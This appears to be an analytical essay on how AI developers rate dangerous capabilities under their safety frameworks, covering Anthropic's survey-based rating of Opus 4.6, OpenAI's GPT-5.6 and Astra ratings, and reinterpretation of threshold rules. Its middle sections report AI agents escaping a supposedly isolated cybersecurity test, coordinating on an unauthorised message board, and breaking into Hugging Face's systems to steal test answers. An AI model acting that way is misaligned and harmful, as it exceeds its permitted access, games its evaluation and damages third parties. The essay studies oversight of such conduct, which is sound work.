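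This benefit doesn't always count against K. A developer can advertise its model's results in mathematics and programming while rating the model below every threshold, and so gain much of the prestige without the obligation. B therefore includes only the prestige that depends on acknowledging the dangerous capability. B is probably largest in cybersecurity, where companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their own software. It is probably smaller for biological weapons, although drug developers value some of the same skills. Exaggeration therefore seems more likely at a cybersecurity threshold than at a biological one.

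## Have developers rated a model too low?

Showing that a developer underestimated a model requires a rating below a threshold and good evidence that the model was above it. Two ratings from 2026 come closest to meeting this standard. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automating AI research. Outside reviewers agreed with that conclusion but judged the evidence for it inadequate. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below its top cybersecurity threshold, and within days the model took part in a break-in at another company. But another of OpenAI's models, for which OpenAI published no rating, carried out most of the attack.

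### A survey of 16 employees

A model reaches Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it can fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development and bring other dangers sooner.

Anthropic used to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold with automated tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out a crossing. Those scores didn't show that the model had crossed the threshold, because the tests consist of short tasks and a researcher's job requires months of coherent work. But Anthropic needed other evidence, and it relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. Its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

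The main survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven employees chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

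METR reviewed this evidence at Anthropic's invitation. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems. The most serious is probably that the lowest answer employees could choose, "unlikely", covered too wide a range of probabilities. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could do the job, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed it met the threshold. A 40% chance is far too high to rule out that the model could do the job. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

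The follow-up was also one-sided. Suppose four of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, and a quarter of each group misread the question and gave the opposite answer. One of the four would answer "unlikely", and three of the other twelve would give a higher answer. Contacting only the six people with high answers would correct the three mistaken ones but miss the mistaken "unlikely", so the final count would be three instead of four. Employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it rated this problem as minor.

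One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had clearly answered a different question and counted the missing answer as a no. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) called this a significant problem. An accurate summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and that one had not answered. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

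The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers too. Employees read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. This wording was even-handed, but it also revealed what depended on the result. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which suggested that a low answer was expected.

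METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work, or how much better a model they have barely used would perform with better tools. Such errors could bias the survey in either direction. The sample was so small that even if all 16 people had clearly said no, as many as 17% of Anthropic's staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. That figure assumes the company chose the 16 at random.

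Anthropic acknowledged that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful tools. In one automated test, the model had performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. The survey covered only modest improvements to the tools, so it did not address what the model could do with the best tools a determined user might build.

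The lowest answer, the selective follow-up, the miscounted response and the table's wording all favoured a low rating. We would expect this if the people involved wanted the model to stay below the threshold, but busy people who wrote the survey quickly and sincerely expected the answer to be no could have produced much the same result. Anthropic also disclosed the five higher answers in its own system card and gave METR the survey questions, which a company trying to hide that its model had crossed the threshold would have been unlikely to do.

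### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Additional material from Anthropic, such as examples of the model's mistakes, also helped. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

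Opus 4.6 is therefore not a known case of underestimation. Anthropic's method could have missed a threshold crossing, but there is no good evidence that it did. If Opus 4.6 was well below the threshold, even a badly biased survey would have given the correct answer. That result would be little evidence that the survey would work for a more capable model, since bias matters more close to the threshold.

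METR's agreement also doesn't justify Anthropic's decision at the time. Anthropic released the model in February, and METR published its review in May. By then, months of public use could help show that the release was safe, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

METR's further objection concerns the threshold more than the survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the model's inability to fully automate research as a reason to consider the risk very low. But AI systems could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while humans choose the overall direction. Even an accurate finding that a model could not replace an entry-level researcher would not rule out such a speedup.

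Anthropic had little to gain from a low rating. Crossing the threshold would have required it to write a case about the model's most immediate risks. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports that met the AI R&D-4 standard for every more capable model, so that its compliance would not depend on such a subjective rating. Under the policy it adopted later in February, if it had become less confident about the model's limits, it would mainly have had to write more comprehensive risk reports.

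Crossing the threshold might still have brought unwelcome attention, but K, the burden of the obligation, was small. The case is therefore weak evidence that obligations cause underestimation. If anything, it suggests that a method can be biased towards low ratings even when the developer has little reason to want a low rating.

### GPT-5.6 and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had much more at stake when it rated GPT-5.6. The largest version, Sol, was its new flagship product, and a Critical rating would have triggered the framework's halt on further development. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rates all three versions as High in cybersecurity but below Critical.

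To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol search for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol could work for days, use a great deal of computing power and pursue many leads in parallel. It found plausible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of a program, including one that its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had only caused to crash. But it never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI attributed mostly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI concluded that, in its tests, Sol could not attack a hardened target from start to finish without human help.

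Results from outside testers broadly agreed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave Sol 197 challenges to find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, some of which involved serious flaws in widely used systems, but none of the nine hardest. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Sol on simulated company networks. On one, Sol completed a 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. On another, which had more defences, Sol never completed the attack, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them.

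On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In that first announcement, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The models had been taking a cybersecurity test in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for ways to pass the test.

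The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives a fuller account of what each model did:

| | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Internal research only | Sale to the public |
| Size | Comparable to Sol | OpenAI's flagship model |
| Part in the break-in | Developed the main attack, took control of servers and obtained administrator-level access | Repeated a method that had already worked, on a different server, and copied small amounts of private data |
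| Published cybersecurity rating | None | High |

OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and work well with other agents, which are separate running copies of a model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents pooled their work on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

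### Had either model reached Critical?

Four days after the disclosure, several critics argued that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three of them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the internal model looked "awfully like" it had met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the framework supported that view. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

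OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, and promised a technical report instead. That report does not rate the internal model, nor does the accompanying summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In its 7 August statement about Astra, OpenAI repeated that Sol was High and not Critical, without naming the internal model.

The critics have a strong case about the internal model. A model can meet the Critical definition by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The agents' goal was to pass a test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they worked for days without human direction. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the definition.

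Johnson also pointed out that the vague definition of Critical weakens the critics' case. One of its two descriptions is of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. He thought it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. A break-in at one company also doesn't establish that a model could attack many critical systems. But a model needs to meet only one description, and the other, about new kinds of attack, fits better. OpenAI could still dispute what counts as new or hardened. The agents relied partly on login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, so not every part of the attack required overcoming strong defences.

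It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to one agent or to a group. OpenAI says the agents achieved much more by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone. Applying the threshold to a group seems fairer, because an attacker who can run one agent can run several. But OpenAI gave some agents far more computing time than its customers can buy, so few attackers could have copied the whole operation in July.

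OpenAI emphasises that it was running the models with reduced safeguards. In later experiments, the instructions and software used in its products made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the same test. This matters for how dangerous Sol was to the public, but it is a poor defence of a capability rating, which is meant to reflect what a model could do without those safeguards.

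The case against Sol's own rating is much weaker. Sol agents repeated an attack that another model had already worked out, and when one of them tried to go further, Hugging Face's systems denied it access. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. The incident shows that Sol could do more when it built on other agents' discoveries than its individual test results suggested. Anyone with a method from elsewhere could benefit in the same way, but this kind of help fits the definition of High.

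Sol's High rating is still defensible on the public evidence. The internal model probably reached Critical, and after July it is difficult to see how OpenAI could have ruled that out, which is the standard it applied to Astra in August. OpenAI did not publish a rating for the internal model, which is a separate problem from rating it too low. The model needed a rating even though it was only for research, because the framework requires OpenAI to apply safeguards to a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release it.

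The internal model had no rating before the attack, perhaps simply because OpenAI had not finished assessing it. The models escaped during tests that were partly meant to measure the internal model's hacking ability. That would not explain why OpenAI still gave no rating in its August report, five weeks after disclosing the incident. In July it had promised to review the incident under the framework with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

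### Evidence outside the test scores

Four days before the date on the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's security staff found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. At least some of the agents were running the internal model. The staff repaired the service and tightened its controls, and the evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

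The technical report does not state whether the people who rated GPT-5.6 knew about this. It might not have changed Sol's rating, but it was evidence of what OpenAI's models could do to real systems. The evidence came from security monitoring rather than a test, so a developer that rates models only by their test scores could unintentionally miss evidence like it.

Breaking into another company to steal the answer can lower a model's measured hacking ability. ExploitGym, the test the models were taking, asks a model to build a working attack from a known flaw. According to OpenAI's system card, a model gets credit only if it uses the assigned flaw, so one that stole the answer would fail the task. In the July runs, OpenAI's scoring did not check whether a model had used the assigned flaw, although the agents believed it did.

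### What a higher rating would have cost OpenAI

A Critical rating for Sol would probably have disrupted the launch of OpenAI's main product, and the earlier analysis predicts the strongest pressure to underestimate in such cases. But the evidence that Sol's rating was too low is weak, and the outside tests generally supported the rating.

A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt work on the internal model, but OpenAI did so anyway. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and those derived from it, and moved the model's weights into restricted storage. After that, a formal rating would have added little practical burden. It could still have embarrassed OpenAI by raising the question of whether the company had been developing a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires.

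A High rating also brings obligations, and at least one depends on a further judgement by OpenAI. In February, critics said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the required protections against the model acting on its own during internal use. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that these protections are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

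Johnson argues that the model behind the July attack clearly had long-range autonomy. Sol probably did too, since OpenAI's system card describes it researching software flaws over several days. Yet the monitoring OpenAI used for much of its other internal work was not running on the July evaluations. OpenAI could respond that a test differs from large-scale internal use. Either way, a developer can acknowledge that a model has crossed a threshold and still avoid part of the obligation by finding that it lacks a second capability.

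### Have evaluation reports become more convincing?

Complaints about weak evidence predate these two cases. In 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that developers published strong test results and then declared their models safe without explaining why. When OpenAI released o3, for example, it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological weapons. o3 matched or clearly outperformed human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered the test nearly exhausted. OpenAI nevertheless rated o3 below High, the level that would have required safeguards against misuse before release, and did not say what result would have changed its mind.

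Some of the essay's other examples concern the scores themselves. Anthropic tested two models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously obtained 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. METR's score for that model was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models, although Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. On one set of cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. According to the essay, the model still had no dangerous hacking ability, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its scores were far too low. The essay's examples were chosen, by its own account, because they were bad, so they do not show how common such errors are.

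Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this matters. One defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests rarely require a model to remember a long project or learn on the job, and that models are much weaker at real work than their scores suggest. But the same reader could not see why, on that view, Anthropic had considered Claude Opus 4 possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 safe. Another reader, giving only a personal account, claimed to have used Sonnet 4 to find unknown software flaws and blamed the companies' lower results on their testers' lack of skill.

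OpenAI's biology reporting has improved since then. The GPT-5.6 system card gives an indicative threshold for each biology test and the basis for it. Because GPT-5.6 exceeded three of the four thresholds for High, OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. It exceeded none of the three for Critical. If OpenAI had applied the same approach to o3, it might well have rated that model High too.

The reasoning about the Critical rating for cybersecurity is less precise. OpenAI says that a complete working attack would have been evidence for a Critical rating, but it doesn't say how many systems a model would have to attack successfully or how well defended they would have to be. The dispute over the Hugging Face incident was about much the same questions.

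Anthropic has given outsiders more to examine and has changed reports in response to criticism. After an earlier review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also expected a revised version. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the company's August 2026 report, the commentator thezvi complains that Anthropic accepts versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

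Comparisons between developers are also misleading when some disclose more than others. METR could criticise the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic had shared the questions. If a developer had based the same decision on an informal conversation among managers and published only the result, reviewers would have had much less to criticise.

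## Why do developers sometimes declare a threshold reached without proof?

In May 2025 Anthropic accepted extra obligations because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI did the same in February and August 2026. This is called precautionary classification. These three prominent cases are the best evidence against a general bias towards low ratings, because developers with that bias would place a model below the threshold when results were ambiguous.

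### Three cautious ratings

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, but released the model with them anyway. These safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, had improved less and kept the weaker safeguards.

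Anthropic's own rules partly required it to treat a threshold as reached without proof. Its policy applied the stricter safeguards both to models that had reached a threshold and to those that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, one for each skill that OpenAI thinks a severe attack requires, and the model passed all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, since none of the tests involves a well-defended target. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High.

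Results from the testing company Irregular were even less conclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's long, multi-stage attack challenges. It succeeded 86% of the time on simulated network attacks, but GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High, succeeded 100% of the time. The two models used different software, so the scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI could still have cited these results to argue for a rating below High, but it did not.

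On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This is the most important of the three cases because a Critical rating can stop development.

### Four possible reasons

A developer may have several motives at once, but each would leave somewhat different traces.

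| Possible reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Sincere caution | The developer accepts the obligation when in doubt, even if this is expensive and the safeguards are not ready |
| Cheap obligations | Cautious ratings come once the safeguards exist, while doubts about expensive thresholds lead to low ratings |
| Protection from blame | Cautious ratings follow incidents, and concern future models more than past ones |
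| Publicity | The developer announces the result prominently, and outside tests find less capability than it implied |

### Were the safeguards already there?

Soon after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model, before it knew whether that model would need them. It wanted to be prepared and to start improving the safeguards early. This early start meant that a cautious rating for that model, Opus 4, would cause little delay. The other drawbacks were also limited. Anthropic expected the classifiers, AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, to add only moderate computing costs, and at first they covered only biological weapons. The company could also remove the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

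This fits the idea that developers are cautious when caution adds little burden, but the burden was small only because Anthropic had already built the safeguards. A company that hoped to deny crossing the threshold for as long as possible would have had little reason to build them early, while one that expected to cross it soon anyway would have had a good reason, since early work avoids a delayed launch. The timing is as consistent with planning to avoid a delay as it is with sincere caution.

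OpenAI prepared in a similar way. In November 2025 it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". Its Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards. Eleven weeks later OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and released it with safeguards that it said had taken months of work.

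The evidence from November does not support the suspicion that OpenAI held the rating down until the safeguards were ready. Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better at hacking than the older GPT-5, and the newer model solved none of the six hardest challenges. However, Irregular had not made full use of a feature that helps the model with long tasks.

The rating of the model in between, GPT-5.2-Codex, is harder to judge. OpenAI placed it below High because its performance was not consistent enough. But on CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI links to consistency, it scored 87%, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance. GPT-5.3-Codex improved more clearly on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. That is a reasonable basis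 for rating them differently, but this close to the threshold, reasonable evaluators could also have first assigned a High rating one model earlier or later.

OpenAI's biology ratings changed in a similar way. In April 2025 it rated o3 below High despite strong test results. In June it described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks online, and for the first time treated a release as High. The new system may have been more capable, but the order of events would also fit a company that became willing to treat a model as High without proof once its safeguards were ready.

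The burden of a threshold's obligations does not explain every rating. Crossing the AI research threshold would have placed little burden on Anthropic in February 2026, but the company still ruled it out for Opus 4.6 based on a weak survey. OpenAI's High rating may have been less burdensome than its framework suggests, because critics dispute whether the company applied all the safeguards the rating required.

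### Did Astra's rating come from new evidence or from July's events?

OpenAI's announcement about Astra came less than four weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra took no part in the attack, and OpenAI presents the model's rating as a separate development. The company wrote on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It published no test results at the time, so outsiders could not check whether the evidence alone justified the announcement.

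Later results suggest that it did. In tests that OpenAI described on 1 September, Astra took over a well-defended browser when the browser opened a single file, escaped the restrictions meant to contain such an attack, and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

When OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, before the break-in, it named a complete working attack on such software as evidence for a Critical rating. Sol had not produced one, but Astra did. OpenAI could therefore reach a different conclusion about Astra without inventing a stricter standard after the break-in. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and it is unclear how much of this evidence it had by 7 August.

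July's events probably made the announcement easier, even if they did not cause it. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Earlier in the week of the announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Because research had already slowed by August, the rating probably disrupted less work than it would have in June.

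The rating still placed new demands on OpenAI. The company began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, whereas the rules it introduced after the break-in covered only training and evaluations. On 18 August many of Astra's workloads were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. If OpenAI had only wanted a gesture that required little effort, it could have delayed the rating until those systems were ready.

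OpenAI sacrificed much less when it later reached a firmer conclusion. By 1 September it had restarted its largest training run and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It announced that judgment in the same post as its conclusion that Astra had reached Critical, and released the model two days later. The August announcement is therefore much better evidence than the September one that OpenAI was willing to make a sacrifice.

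A wish to avoid blame would also explain part of what happened. After the break-in, another surprise from an OpenAI model would have been very damaging, and a public warning offered some protection. The administration was also developing a process for evaluating models before release when OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay this one.

This motive explains OpenAI's treatment of the unnamed research model that carried out most of the attack better than sincere caution does. OpenAI published no rating for that model, and a Critical rating would have been embarrassing. Rating Astra Critical mainly showed that the company was taking precautions with its next product. A developer that was equally cautious about both models would have rated both or explained why it could not.

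### Is caution a form of advertising?

OpenAI gave the Astra story to Axios before publishing it. Opus 4 also attracted attention at its launch. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to synthesise "something like COVID". A company that wanted only to comply with its policy could have been quieter, but critics usually ask developers to disclose serious risks publicly.

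The accusation of overstatement is strongest for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs a competitor, but others had doubts too. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Wiblin, whose earlier video critics considered too alarmist, put the odds that the model's hacking ability had been overstated at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

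Mythos is a better test of whether developers overstate capabilities than the three cautious ratings are. A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability has not claimed that the model has it, so a later negative result would not prove that the developer exaggerated. But Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence for each claim. The research group combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws, then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people saw little difference between the two models because they looked at an early version of Mythos,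 or at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

The evidence that Mythos was much better at *finding* flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, serious recorded flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms elsewhere and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

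So one of Anthropic's two claims holds up well, and the other may be overstated. Some of the scores in the index came from the developers themselves, so it isn't fully independent. But the UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On one of the institute's networks, Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

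These results make it unlikely that Anthropic invented a dangerous capability to attract attention. Publicity may still have been a motive, because a true warning can be good advertising. A developer that benefits from seeming powerful may announce its striking results and say less about the dull ones. Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting access to Mythos, which makes the announcement more credible, though the prestige may have been worth more than the lost sales.

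### Why caution is easier when it is cheap

The three cautious ratings rule out the simplest form of the suspicion, that developers deny crossing a threshold until someone proves they have crossed it. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with an equally strong bias at every threshold, but they are compatible with a bias that grows as the obligation becomes more burdensome.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed and the developer rates it below the threshold, there is a 20% chance that someone will prove the rating wrong, and the developer would then lose 500. The expected penalty for a low rating is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 × 500, or 30. If the obligation costs 10, the developer does better by declaring the threshold reached. If the obligation costs 100, it does better by giving the low rating, unless it is certain that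 the model has crossed. Its choice could make it look responsible in the first case and evasive in the second, even though its doubts about the model are the same.

The public record fits this pattern but does not establish it. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it ruled out the need for the more demanding ASL-4. OpenAI rated Sol High and ruled out Critical. Both decisions may have been right, since a model reaches the lower level first and may still be far from the higher one. Developers also announce cautious ratings, but if staff resolve a doubt in favour of a low rating, the public may never learn of it. Three cases therefore cannot show how often developers act on doubt.

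Of the three cases, only Astra's involved an obligation that could have stopped development, and OpenAI accepted it before the safeguards were ready. This is evidence of caution even when a threshold has serious consequences for the developer. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI had just had a major incident, which had already slowed its research and made a low rating riskier.

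## Do developers change the rules instead of the measurements?

A government that expects a deficit of 3.5% of GDP can avoid breaching a 3% limit without publishing a false forecast. It can change what counts towards the deficit, or persuade other governments to loosen the limit. AI developers have more freedom to change the rules, because they write their own thresholds and decide what each one requires. A developer can therefore measure a model honestly, announce that it has crossed a threshold, and still avoid the obligation by changing what the threshold requires.

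### How governments got around the deficit limit

*Good, Bad or Ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2004) models a government that has to meet a fiscal rule. The government can make real cuts or use creative accounting, which lowers the reported deficit without improving the public finances. Its choice depends largely on how transparent the budget is, because outsiders can spot tricks more easily in a transparent one. The same rule can therefore produce real cuts in one country and mostly tricks in another.

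In a simplified example, a government has to remove one point from its deficit using tricks, real cuts or both, and the burden of each method rises with the square of the amount used. If both methods are equally burdensome, the government uses half a point of each. If transparency makes tricks three times as burdensome, it uses a quarter of a point of tricks. If a recession makes real cuts three times as burdensome instead, it uses three-quarters of a point of tricks.

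France used such a method in 1997, the year whose deficits helped decide which countries could join the euro. The telephone company France Télécom paid the state 37.5 billion francs, about 0.45% of GDP, to take over the future pensions of the company's civil servants. The EU's statistical office allowed France to count the payment as revenue. This lowered France's reported deficit from about 3.5% of GDP to 3.0%, but the state would be paying the pensions for decades. A forecast that included the payment would have been accurate, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would not have detected the method.

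Governments have also changed the rules. France and Germany exceeded the 3% deficit limit from 2002, and in November 2003 the EU's finance ministers put the disciplinary procedures against them on hold. In 2005 the EU kept the 3% figure but widened the exceptions. Previously, a recession normally excused an excessive deficit only if GDP fell by at least 2% in a year. After the reform, any annual fall could be enough, as could a long period of very slow growth.

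France and Germany were over the limit when they helped to loosen it, though there were also good arguments for the change. Forcing a government to make cuts in a weak economy can deepen a slump, and Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, had called the rules "stupid" in 2002 because they were rigid.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so the dispute about this model is over what that rating required. A table in OpenAI's framework lists the risks of each capability level in one column and the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against misalignment, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own, before large-scale internal use. The safeguards column lists no further condition.

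The risk column does mention one. It describes a model that can get around OpenAI's monitoring and containment, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy here means enough independence to, for example, carry out a cyberattack without human direction. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex did.

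OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable as policy, since a safeguard is less useful where the risk it addresses is absent, but it fits less well with the rest of the framework. The framework lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that OpenAI may use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI was meant to document a lack of autonomy as evidence in a safeguards report, not use it as a reason to skip the report.

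Another table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category. That appears to support the critics, but the table lists the report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to models with that ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, says that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards. The critics' reading was therefore the natural one, though the text was not entirely clear.

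The evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was also weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Analysing software for that long is easier than running an attack without direction, but the observation makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out.

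OpenAI applied two different burdens of proof to the same model. It accepted the High rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because nobody had shown otherwise. If OpenAI had also required itself to rule out long-range autonomy, the safeguards would probably have applied even under its own interpretation.

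OpenAI had already been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed activity afterwards and could not block a harmful action. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report.

### The complaint under California law

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by departing from its published framework. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

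OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the substitute tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the complaint is known. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, considers this too small to deter a company valued at $730 billion.

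It is also unclear which document a court would apply. The complaint relies on the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has a separate compliance document that it names as its framework under the California law. In that document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations in general terms and says the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. The compliance document is undated, so it may not have applied in February. If it did, OpenAI could argue that the disputed safeguards were only a voluntary promise.

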